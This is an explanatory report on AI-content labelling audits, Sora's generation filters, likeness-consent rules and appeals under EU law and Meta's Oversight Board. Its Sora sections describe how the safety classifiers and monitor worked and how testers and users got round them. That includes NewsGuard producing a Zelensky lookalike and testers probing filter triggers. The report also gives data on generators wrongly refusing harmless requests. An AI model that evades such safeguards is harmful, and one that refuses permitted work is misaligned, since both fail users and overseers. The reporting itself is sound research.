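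Roughly a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On Instagram the researchers found only 13 such posts, three of which had a label. They report that 58% of the AI content on TikTok lacked a label on June 16 and 41% on June 26, even counting a hashtag or caption as disclosure. The 41% looks too low. Their breakdown for that date lists 62% of AI videos as disclosed in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland. Weighted by the number of AI videos found in each country (49, 50 and 62), these shares average about 41% disclosed, which leaves 59% undisclosed, so the report may have confused the two figures.

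Creators had applied all but one of the labels on TikTok. Of the videos made entirely with AI, 53% carried a label or other disclosure, compared with 17% of those that mixed AI and other footage. The museum's five-minute film is mixed, since ten seconds of it are AI-generated.

### Short videos with AI hashtags

*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a larger sample and checked for unnecessary labels as well as missing ones. The sample contained 12,315 videos posted with hashtags such as #ai and #aiart. About 52% of the YouTube Shorts and 37% of the TikToks had an AI label. Only eight creators in the sample were active on both platforms, and one of them had labelled almost every Short and almost no TikToks.

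Those percentages don't measure label coverage, because some of the videos did not need a label. Kuipers therefore reviewed 616 videos, half from each platform and half of them labelled, and checked each one against its platform's rules. Two coders assessed the first 140 videos, and one coder assessed the rest.

| | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, label required | 49 | 151 |
| Labelled, label not required | 105 | 3 |
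| Unlabelled, label required | 29 | 74 |
| Unlabelled, label not required | 125 | 80 |

Kuipers calculates from this that YouTube labelled 63% of the videos that needed it (49 of 78) and TikTok 67% (151 of 225). But the review sample was half labelled by design, whereas only 37% of the TikToks in the full collection had a label. Unlabelled videos should therefore count for more. If L is the share of all videos with a label, a the share of labelled videos that needed one, and b the share of unlabelled videos that needed one, then

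coverage = La / [La + (1 − L)b]

For TikTok, L is 0.369, a is 151/154 and b is 74/154, so coverage is 54%. The same correction gives 65% for YouTube, which moves it from below TikTok to above it.

Two-thirds of the labels on YouTube Shorts were unnecessary, nearly all because they were on clearly unrealistic AI videos, which YouTube's rules did not require to be labelled. Such videos also accounted for 85% of the missing labels on TikTok, because Kuipers read TikTok's rules as requiring labels on them. Stanusch and colleagues, writing in the same month, quote TikTok's guidelines as requiring labels on realistic scenes and people. On that reading, most of the 74 labels counted as missing on TikTok would not have been required.

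### Deepfakes on risky topics in 2026

The most recent feed sample focuses on the videos and images that should most clearly be labelled under EU law. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks to society, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five to AI itself. After they removed duplicates and posts that would be impractical to code, 10,722 posts remained. They had to scrape the labels from the platforms' pages and apps because the official data access for researchers does not include them.

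Three of the researchers then coded a random subsample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, using the European Commission's deepfake criteria. They judged each post as someone with limited digital skills might see it, watching once at normal speed. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label, whether the creator or the platform had added it.

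Chance alone gives that result a wide margin of error, from about 20% to 47%. The figures for individual platforms are even less reliable. Coverage of AI content and deepfakes in the risk-related posts ranged from 20% to 50%, but with 43 deepfakes spread over four platforms, one more label could change a platform's score by around nine percentage points. X's sample also included still images, while those from Instagram and YouTube contained only short videos.

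Posts found through AI keywords had labels much more often. Their creators may have been more willing to declare AI use or less inclined to remove signals, or the platforms may have used the keyword as a clue.

Few of the unlabelled posts disclosed in another way how they were made. Of 141 posts made with AI or 3D graphics, 31 had a visible mark in the picture, and 25 of those also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Fourteen of the marks were just a small Gemini sign in the corner. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

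Coders often had to discuss what counted as a deepfake. After the first 50 posts, two people coded each one, and they agreed on the deepfake label 84.3% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of about 50.6%, kappa is (0.843 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.68. Across the main categories it ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, which is conventionally considered moderate to substantial agreement. Kuipers's two coders reached 0.68 and 0.69 on simpler questions. The coders settled all their disagreements by discussion, but a different team could have judged borderline cases differently and counted more or fewer than 43 deepfakes.

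The count probably misses the most convincing fakes, because the coders classified a post as generated only if they saw clear signs. They marked 14 posts as unclear. Five posts that they had called unclear or free of AI turned out to carry a platform's AI label. They would have had no way to identify a convincing fake without a label, and if such fakes are common, true coverage is below 33%.

Platforms also delete some deepfakes, and an audit of surviving posts doesn't count those deletions. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, three of the deepfakes were gone from TikTok and one from Instagram, but none from X or YouTube.

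Ads may disclose AI use even less often than ordinary posts. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and some of the flagged files may not have been AI-made. But even if only half of them were AI-made, the disclosure rate would still be close to zero.

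### What has improved since 2025

Platforms now add far more of the labels themselves. Creators had applied 96% of the AI labels on TikTok in Kuipers's sample, compared with 37% in the 2026 sample by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large change. Instagram's website showed no AI labels in mid-2025 but displayed them by August 2026.

Indicator's two audits provide the best evidence of progress over a short period, since the same publication tested the same five platforms in March and September. The September test used more tools, so comparing only files from Google, Meta and OpenAI is safer than comparing the full results. Instagram labelled all five of those files in September, after labelling only 14% in March, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. TikTok labelled three out of five and YouTube one out of two, so neither result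 shows a clear change.

Across all 10,722 posts, newer uploads carried labels more often. The share of YouTube posts with labels rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the company introduced automatic detection. This might reflect better detection, but people could also have been posting more AI video. AI labels appeared on 19% of the risk-related posts on Instagram and 1% of those on X. It is also unclear how much of this gap comes from labelling, because we don't know how many of those posts were AI-generated.

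The audit figures of 33% in 2025 and 61% in 2026 concern automatic labels on test files, while the later 33% concerns any platform label on deepfakes that strangers had posted, so the three figures do not form a single trend. The audits also predate a recent change at Instagram. On December 2, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the platform was putting more of the responsibility for labelling on creators.

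### What platforms report to the EU

Outside audits are still needed because the EU's transparency database contains little information about AI labels. Platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements to the database in six months, according to the European Commission, but AI labels account for fewer than 1% of the "Synthetic Media" statements that Sekwenz examined.

The format for filing statements allows platforms to report labels. According to the European Commission's technical guide, *API and Schema*, a platform can mark an item as both video and synthetic media and give "labelled content" as the measure taken. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only Instagram and X, of the four platforms they studied, seemed to use the synthetic media tag. TikTok, with its three billion labels, and YouTube apparently did not. A platform may think that an informational label restricts nothing and so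 needs no statement.

Even Instagram's entries contain almost no information about labelling. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of its statements concerned synthetic media, and 99.97% of those reported removal or demotion. If 99.97% of the 31 million Instagram statements in Sekwenz's data also reported removal or demotion, fewer than 10,000 could have reported only a label. Yet Meta reports over a trillion views of AI labels on Instagram in a single month.

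Platforms acted on their own initiative in about 98% of the synthetic media statements in the DSA Transparency Database, and very few statements came from user reports. The database counts statements, not individual posts, and does not record how many AI videos a platform recognized but left unlabelled. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) reports that early studies also found reliability problems that limited the database's practical use.

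### A protocol for a sound audit

An audit that avoided most of these problems would combine both methods:

1. Choose the rule before collecting anything, either the EU's deepfake criteria or the platform's own policy, and publish the coding instructions.
2. Generate several harmless clips with each tool, include at least one open-weight model, and record every mark in each file before uploading it.
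3. Upload each clip once intact and once without its metadata. The difference shows how far the platform depends on metadata.
4. Upload genuine camera footage as well, some of it with Content Credentials from the camera. If 300 genuine clips produce no wrong labels, the rate of mislabelling for similar footage is probably below 1%.
5. Use several accounts, phones and computers. Check for labels after a day and again after a week, in the app and on the website, and note who applied each label and whether viewers can see it without clicking.
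6. Download every post and test which marks remain.
7. For the feed sample, search for ordinary topics and keep AI hashtags separate. Save the posts immediately, and have two people code them without seeing labels or captions.
8. Collect enough posts. Estimating coverage to within ten percentage points takes about 96 deepfakes per platform. If 11% of posts are deepfakes, as in the risk-related searches, that means coding roughly 900 posts on each platform, where Rijsbosch and colleagues coded 100.
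9. If the sample contains a fixed number of labelled posts, weight the results back to their real share. Report the margin of error and the coders' agreement, then repeat the audit with the same files and searches.

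## Restricting what users can generate, and how they respond

A company that runs a video generator can refuse to make a clip, while marks, labels and audits deal with clips that already exist. OpenAI restricted what Sora would generate, and changed the rules several times in the first weeks after the app's launch. Studios, actors and bereaved families thought the rules were too loose, while many users thought they were too strict or could not work out what they were.

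### How Sora checked a request

Suppose the museum had asked Sora for its bridge clip and supplied an old photograph as a starting image. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), classifiers would first have checked the prompt and the photograph. If they flagged either one, Sora would not have generated the clip, which OpenAI calls input blocking. If both passed, Sora would have made the clip and run a second round of checks, called output blocking, on its frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. One of these checks was a "reasoning monitor", a model OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to pictures and text together. The museum would have seen the clip only if it passed this second round.

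The original Sora of 2024 worked in a similar way. A video takes at least a few seconds to generate, and OpenAI used that time to run slower, more precise checks without making users wait longer. It checked text and images together, because a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can combine into a forbidden request. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words.

Some restrictions changed the user's prompt instead of refusing it. A language model rewrote prompts before they reached the original Sora, removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms and changing requests for the style of a living artist. Users could receive a video without knowing that their prompt had been changed.

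OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on thousands of prompts that testers had written to provoke bad output. It ran them through a version of the model without the usual refusals, then measured how many of the resulting videos the filters blocked:

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
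| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The harmless videos in such a test are probably close to what the rules prohibit, so ordinary requests should be wrongly blocked less often. But a regular user would notice even a low rate of false blocks. If each harmless request had an independent 3% chance of being blocked, someone who made 20 would have a 46% chance of at least one block. The published results also have no row for copyrighted characters, the subject of many of the complaints that followed.

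A classifier can also perform much worse on one type of image than its overall accuracy suggests. In 2024 OpenAI wanted Sora to reject uploaded pictures of real children but accept cartoons and drawings of children. In a test on almost 5,000 images, the classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children. It also flagged 323 of the 1,050 fictional ones, so someone trying to animate a drawing of a child had a nearly one in three chance of being wrongly rejected. OpenAI described its approach to minors as cautious, and few people would want it to miss more real children to accept more drawings.

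The filters also let a good deal through. In October 2025, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked Sora for videos of 20 false news stories then in circulation. Sora produced 16 of them, including 11 on the first attempt (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). The analysts could not tell why it had blocked the other four. The test was small, and the analysts left out claims that centred on named public officials.

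OpenAI has kept the same design after the end of Sora. It describes checks on the request, the inputs and the finished picture for ChatGPT Images 2.5, its image tool from September 2026.

### Consent to the use of a likeness

Sora's filters treated a person's face and voice differently from other content, since whether a clip was acceptable could depend on whether that person had agreed to it. The "characters" feature, which OpenAI first called "cameos", recorded that agreement. People could choose who could use their likeness and write their own limits, such as no videos involving political commentary, according to Creative Bloq. By March 2026 they could switch on a stricter setting that restricted major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. They could also see every video that featured them, including other users' unpublished drafts.

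For everybody else, OpenAI relied on blocking. At launch, it restricted uploads of images with photorealistic people, blocked all video uploads, and did not let users generate public figures from text. Developers who used Sora through the API could not generate real people at all, and some of them asked in the *Sora 2 API* thread on OpenAI's forum for the consent feature that app users had.

Blocking protects a person only if the filter recognizes them. NewsGuard's analysts could not generate a video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by using his name, but on October 10 they got around the block and generated a convincing lookalike. The same attempt failed on October 15 and 16. OpenAI may have fixed the filter by then, though its results also varied from one try to the next.

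In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed its rule on photographs, letting users animate pictures of family and friends if they first declared that the people shown had consented. That declaration is a much weaker safeguard than a character, because the person in the photograph takes no part in it. To compensate, OpenAI applied tighter filters to these videos than to those made with characters. If the museum's old photograph showed workmen on the bridge, the launch rules would probably have stopped the upload. The new rules would have required the museum to declare that the workmen had consented, even though they died decades ago.

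### Who pressed OpenAI to change the rules

The first dispute was over copyrighted characters. According to a later description by 404 Media, the launch policy let users generate these characters unless the owner had opted out, and SpongeBob and Pikachu soon appeared throughout the app. On October 3, 2025, three days after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Sora update #1* that owners would get finer control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with owners who took part.

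This did not satisfy the film studios. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Disney, Netflix and others, insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. An opt-out rule requires every owner to monitor every new generator, while an opt-in rule requires the toolmaker to recognize every protected character, including obscure ones.

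Recognizing characters proved difficult. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that by October 8 Sora was also blocking public-domain characters, such as Steamboat Willie. When the reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, a notice warned of "similarity to third-party content". Later that month OpenAI let users turn pets and objects into reusable characters, and eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reported that its starter set included Dracula.

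A Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli and Square Enix also complained. OpenAI replied in early November that it had guardrails against generating well-known characters without their owners' consent, Fortune (2025) reported. In December Disney licensed about 200 characters for Sora, then left the partnership when OpenAI announced the closure in March, according to *Sora 2*, a blog post by invideo, which sells video tools. On that account, OpenAI permitted Disney characters, then prohibited them, then obtained a licence, all in less than three months.

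The written rule for living performers hardly changed, but OpenAI had to enforce it better. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had generated videos of him although he had never opted in, and he told his union, SAG-AFTRA. Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had already opted their clients out. On October 20, Cranston, the union, the agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that OpenAI had promised stronger guardrails and, by the union's account, had apologized. NPR (2025) added that OpenAI would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down existing videos that broke the policy.

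OpenAI's ban on videos of public figures did not at first cover the dead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and that Carlin's family pressed OpenAI to act. OpenAI then let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask for those figures to be excluded, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

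In mid-October, OpenAI paused all Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected, although he died in 1968 and so would hardly have counted as recently deceased. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, the company also let the estates of other historical figures opt out, but maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. Both had a point, since the videos that upset her were mostly mockery, but a pause on every depiction also rules out a careful reconstruction for a history lesson.

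Dead people therefore had less protection than cartoon characters. OpenAI blocked videos of a well-known character until its owner agreed, but allowed videos of a dead celebrity until an estate complained. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, noted that users could still depict dead celebrities after OpenAI tightened its rules. Estates have some legal leverage. In California, for instance, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. But if a dead person had no estate, or their relatives had never heard of Sora, nobody would ask OpenAI to block the videos.

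Users mostly pressed for fewer restrictions instead, with less success. In 2024, feedback from artists persuaded OpenAI to let paying customers download videos without the visible logo, and artists also called uploads of real people a valuable tool. But the complaints of October 2025 did not bring the copyrighted characters back. The March 2026 rule on photographs gave users more freedom, and OpenAI presented it as a way to allow more creative expression, but it is unclear whether complaints contributed to the change.

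### What users wrote under Sora videos

Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments under 41 videos on Sora. They chose only videos with at least ten comments and excluded very short remarks. They coded comments as they collected them and used the early results to look for detailed threads about users' practices or ethical concerns. They stopped when further comments produced no new themes.

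Two team members coded the comments by noting the ideas in each one and grouping related ideas into themes. The whole team then met to agree on the result. The paper doesn't report how often the coders agreed or how many comments belonged to each theme, and it quotes comments without tracing them to individual accounts. The team used ChatGPT to brainstorm high-level insights, then reviewed them.

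Many commenters praised the videos or described flinching at them. Others looked at water, shadows and reflections to decide whether a scene could have happened, and one objected that ducks don't have hands.

As viewers became creators, they asked others how they had made their videos and wanted to see the prompts. Some regarded a good prompt as property, warned its author not to reveal it, and accused others of theft. Sora had a remix button that encouraged users to build on one another's videos, but commenters still expected credit. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because generated video is hard to edit afterwards, so the prompt is the main creative contribution. They suggest that a platform could pay the original creator for each remix while keeping the prompt hidden.

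Some users forgot that they were watching AI video, although the app contained nothing else. They worried about older people and Facebook users who might see the clips elsewhere. Some also suspected that commenters were bots.

**Disputes over the rules.** Users complained that Sora had blocked innocent videos without explaining why, and that they had no way to appeal. One wrote, "AI allowed this yesterday but not today." Others shared ways to get around the filters and treated the restrictions as puzzles. Users also criticised people who had made videos of celebrities without consent or shown disrespect to the dead.

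These rebukes suggest that users had norms of their own, some close to OpenAI's rules. Shen and colleagues describe a community that both evaded the filters and policed itself, but without account histories they can't show that the same people did both. When the quoted workarounds mention a subject, it is usually a cartoon, while the rebukes concern real people. Users may care more about rules that protect people than about rules that protect a studio's characters. It is also unknown whether any rebuke led someone to delete a video, since they all appeared under clips that were already public.

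The sample supports only modest conclusions. Forty-one videos with at least ten comments each would have at least 410 comments, so the researchers analysed at most 62% of them. They also deliberately looked for threads about ethical concerns, so the sample can show that somebody held a view but not how common it was. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only public comments in English, from an early stage of the platform. Users who gave up after a few refusals may never have commented. The paper doesn't date the comments, so readers can't match complaints about changing rules to particular changes, although OpenAI's record that October makes the complaints easy to believe.

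### Whether users object to the rules or to their opacity

Shen and colleagues conclude that many users did not reject moderation as such, but wanted "consistency, explanation, and control, not anarchy". Some of the quoted comments fit this, including a direct request for transparent moderation, but others don't. One user wanted OpenAI to remove all content violations. The people who shared ways around a block on a cartoon evidently knew what the block was for, so a clearer explanation would have told them nothing new.

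A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum supports the authors' reading better. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a user called GunnarAndRiby described trying to make a video of his son's teddy bear and toy rabbit as an intro for a homemade game. The moderation system blocked the request, and the error message gave no reason. Another forum member guessed that the toys might resemble copyrighted characters. The father later submitted nearly the same image three times, and Sora accepted it twice and blocked it once. He couldn't find out which rule he was supposed to have broken, so he did not dispute any.

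His case also involved inconsistency, which an explanation can't fix. Users of other generators have had the same problem. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools on interactive storytelling tasks, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some of the refusals in that test disappeared when the researchers tried again.

How often a generator refuses also depends heavily on which company runs it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, got no picture for 21.2% of its requests to Google's Nano Banana 2, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44% of the prompts about race, including some neutral descriptions without slurs, sex or violence. Many of the benchmark's prompts touch on sensitive subjects, so an ordinary user would see fewer refusals. The gap still suggests that the companies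 set very different limits, and a user whose request is refused might understand the reason but disagree with it.

Many Sora users did object to the limits themselves. Futurism quoted people who called the tightened app "literally unusable for anything even remotely creative". In the forum thread *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, paying customers understood why OpenAI added the visible watermark but opposed it because it spoiled their videos for professional use. Several offered to verify their identity or accept legal liability in exchange for files without the watermark, which suggests that they would have accepted a different form of control.

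The most detailed evidence comes from outside video. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which queer artists used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for images and GPT-4 for text. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of their 2,092 image requests, or 19%. The artists objected mainly to what the company considered safe. They had requests blocked for nudity in art, gay erotic poetry and pictures critical of the police, and one artist asked who had decided that a queer perspective was not safe for work. Another agreed that there were many things he would not want the tools to make. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell where the boundaries were, since the same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. Most were more interested in probing the models' limits than in using them for their art, so their rejection rate is probably higher than other users would see.

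Explanations seem to help users see restrictions as fair. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of moderation on Facebook, cites research in which people were more likely to consider a removal fair if they knew the platform's guidelines or had received a reason. People can still disagree with a decision they consider fair. The research also concerned published posts, and users may feel differently about a refused prompt because they lose a few minutes rather than an audience.

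On this evidence, Shen and colleagues' claim is about half right. Few users wanted no rules at all, and many resented refusals they could not understand. But a substantial number understood the rules and thought them too strict, so better explanations would not have satisfied them. Addressing the queer artists' complaints would require a different policy, and the father with the teddy bear needed a more reliable filter as much as an explanation.

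OpenAI also had a reason to keep its explanations short. Before the first Sora launched, its testers found that they could learn what triggered the filters through repeated attempts and adjust their requests. A message identifying the exact trigger would let anyone do this faster. A toolmaker can avoid most of that risk by naming only the rule, as Sora did when it blocked Dracula for resembling third-party content. The reporter then knew which rule the filter had applied, but the refusal was probably still a mistake, since Bram Stoker's novel has long been out of copyright.

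## Handling appeals over labels and removals

Creators usually have more ways to object when a platform removes their AI video than when it labels their genuine footage as AI-made. The options for someone who appears in a video without consent depend on whether the video is sexual, which platform hosts it and where the person lives.

### Genuine footage with an AI label

Suppose the museum uploads real archive film of its bridge to YouTube, and YouTube's classifier labels it as AI-generated because of the flicker and grain. The museum can remove the label by changing its answer about AI use to No in YouTube Studio, where creators manage their uploads. It doesn't have to submit the original reel or wait for a decision.

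YouTube doesn't let creators dispute labels based on its own AI tools or on C2PA metadata showing full AI generation. If a museum's software used AI to remove a scratch from footage and left a C2PA record of the repair, the museum could dispute a label under YouTube's May 2026 announcement, but not under the stricter wording of YouTube's help page.

Gao and colleagues surveyed platforms' written rules in spring 2025. Thirteen platforms said they labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeals process for human-made content that had been mislabelled. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube stated that users could not remove or override AI labels themselves, though YouTube has since relaxed its rule. Some platforms may consider complaints even if their written rules don't mention it.

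| Label | Can the uploader remove it? |
|---|---|
| YouTube, from its classifier | Yes, unless staff have confirmed it |
| YouTube, from its own AI tools | No |
| YouTube, from C2PA metadata showing full AI generation | No |
| TikTok, automatic (2025 rule) | No |
| Vimeo, automatic (2025 rule) | No, but the uploader can appeal |
| Pinterest, automatic (2025 rule) | Only by appealing |
| X, automatic | Not in Roboin's small test |

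A wrong label can also lead to penalties. Gao and colleagues found that five platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, penalized users who repeatedly failed to disclose AI content. If a classifier keeps mistaking a creator's camera footage for AI-generated video, the platform may treat the creator as repeatedly failing to disclose AI use. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board asked the company to publish its criteria for these penalties.

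### The "Made with AI" dispute of 2024

The best-known dispute over mislabelling concerned photographs. In May 2024 Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" if their metadata contained an industry-standard AI signal. Editing programs also added these signals after minor repairs, such as removing a speck of dust from a photo of the Galata Tower. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, told TechCrunch that June that Instagram had forced the label onto one of his pictures even though he had unticked the option. He suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it.

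The photographers objected to the label's wording. Meta's software had often correctly detected the use of AI in their files, so many of them would have lost an appeal decided only on whether AI had been used.

Meta responded to complaints about its "Made with AI" label by changing it for everyone instead of ruling on individual cases. On July 1, 2024, it renamed the label "AI info", conceding that the old label had not always matched people's expectations. That September, it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited.

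Photographers won a better rule by complaining. Meta still keeps the label for edited content in the menu, so a photographer who removes a speck of dust should no longer get a conspicuous one. But neither Facebook nor Instagram described a way to appeal AI labels in the pages that Gao and colleagues collected a year later.

### EU rights after a removal

Suppose TikTok removes a museum's AI-generated clip of a collapsing bridge because its systems mistake the clip for a fake news report. Most platforms handle such a case like any other removal. Gao and colleagues found that only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when discussing the moderation of AI content, and neither explained whether it treated AI content differently.

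In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) would also require TikTok to send the museum a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or platform rule that the clip allegedly broke, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to challenge the removal. If TikTok thought the clip was falsely presented as news, the museum would at least know to reply that its caption gave the date and called the scene a reconstruction.

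Article 20 gives the museum at least six months to complain to TikTok, free of charge. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision, so TikTok can't leave it to software alone. If the complaint shows that the clip broke no rule, TikTok must restore it without undue delay.

If TikTok refuses, the museum can take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21. It may choose any body that a national regulator has certified for this kind of dispute. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. TikTok must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding. If TikTok still won't restore the clip, the museum would have to go to court.

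Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, though not from the duty to give reasons.

### Whether an AI label triggers those rights

It is less clear whether the museum could use the same rights against a wrong label on its archive film. Article 17 covers restrictions on payments, accounts and a post's visibility if the platform imposes them because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. It gives removal and demotion as examples of visibility restrictions but doesn't mention labels. YouTube says an ordinary AI label doesn't affect a video's reach or earnings. Platforms also allow AI video, so the label doesn't imply that the museum has broken a rule.

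There are also arguments for allowing appeals over labels. The European Commission's reporting format for statements of reasons has an entry for labels, which platforms sometimes use. A label may also imply that the uploader broke the rules, if the platform added it because they failed to make a required disclosure. And where users can choose to see less AI content, as in TikTok's test, a mislabelled film could reach fewer people.

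Going by the text of the DSA, Article 17 probably doesn't cover a purely informative label, but it probably does cover one that reduces a video's reach. It applies more clearly when a platform withholds money. If X suspended payments to a war reporter in the EU for 90 days because it mistook real footage for undisclosed AI video, the reporter would be entitled to reasons and a complaint procedure. Before the suspension, the reporter might have had no such rights over the label that led to it.

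### The Oversight Board's rulings on deceptive video

People in any country who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can appeal to its Oversight Board, which accepts only a small number of cases. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it does not have to adopt them.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an advertisement in which a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted a gambling app. According to The Verge Today's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*, the advertisement had been viewed more than 600,000 times and reported more than 50 times. The Board found that Meta's reviewers lacked the power to enforce the company's rules against such scams.

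For deceptive footage of events, the Board has preferred labels to removal. In November 2025 it agreed that Meta could leave up a manipulated protest video concerning the Philippines, but thought it should have carried a "High-Risk" label. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reported that the video had about 100,000 viewers. Meta had queued it for fact-checkers, who never reached it because of the volume of posts. The video was digitally altered, but may not have involved generative AI.

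In March 2026, the Board took the same approach to the AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. Meta had argued that the post needed no AI label and didn't meet its threshold for removing misinformation, which is a direct contribution to a risk of imminent physical harm. The Board agreed that the post should stay up but required a "High Risk AI" label. Some members wanted posts with such labels to be demoted or excluded from recommendations.

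*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* reports that the Oversight Board's questions prompted Meta to investigate the accounts behind the page. The page had been eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators. Meta disabled three of the accounts and removed the page along with the video, which left nothing to label. The news site GMX nevertheless reported that Meta would label the video within seven days.

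The Board also recommended a separate Community Standard, Meta's term for its content rules, on the provenance, labelling and disclosure of AI content. When the Board asked for visible Content Credentials, Meta promised to improve how it showed users where content came from, but acknowledged that "there is meaningful work ahead".

Another case ended without a ruling. In November 2025, a Facebook page posted an apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, complaining about robocalls. Hundreds of users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, but Meta found no breach of its misinformation policy and no need for an AI label. The uploader then deleted the post, and in May 2026, when Magyar was already prime minister, the Board dropped the case, as the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician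 Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) explains.

### People depicted without their consent

Someone who finds a fake video of herself on Meta's platforms may have to report it herself. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two other users reported it. One of them told the Oversight Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Nobody at Meta reviewed the video until the Board raised the case, and Meta then decided only to hide it from people under 18.

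Meta's rule against non-consensual intimate imagery requires a sign that the person depicted did not consent. That can be a vengeful caption, a report from the police or another trusted source, or a report from the person depicted. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was real, because she had not reported the video. It would have removed the video if she had. The company distrusts reports from friends because it can't verify them, and a false report could lead it to remove content that an adult had chosen to share.

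In June 2026, the Oversight Board ordered the removal of an AI-generated sexualized video of a woman. It reasoned that AI-generated sexual impersonation is non-consensual by default, and that a label would not help because sharing and watching the video causes harm even when people know it is fake. The Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* recommends letting users designate "connected accounts", such as friends or relatives, who could report on their behalf. This would help many people, but perhaps not the woman in this case, who no longer had an account. Some members therefore wanted users to be able to report videos of people they recognized who had no account. The Board also asked for a separate reporting category for sexual impersonation that would be available worldwide, since Meta's specialized form was open only to residents of Texas and Florida.

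When a fake isn't sexual, Meta's rules give the person in it less protection. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) describes a manipulated news interview with a young woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. In the altered version, she claimed to hold an official health post and ate junk food while giving dietary advice. Commenters ridiculed her weight and her hijab. Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private people applies only if the person depicted reports it, and she had not. A report from her might still have failed, because Meta reads the rule as covering changes to how a person looks, not to what they appear to do.

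The Board overturned that decision on September 17, 2026. Meta said in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that it would comply within seven days and, where it could, act on identical posts in the same context. It had not yet responded to the Board's recommendations.

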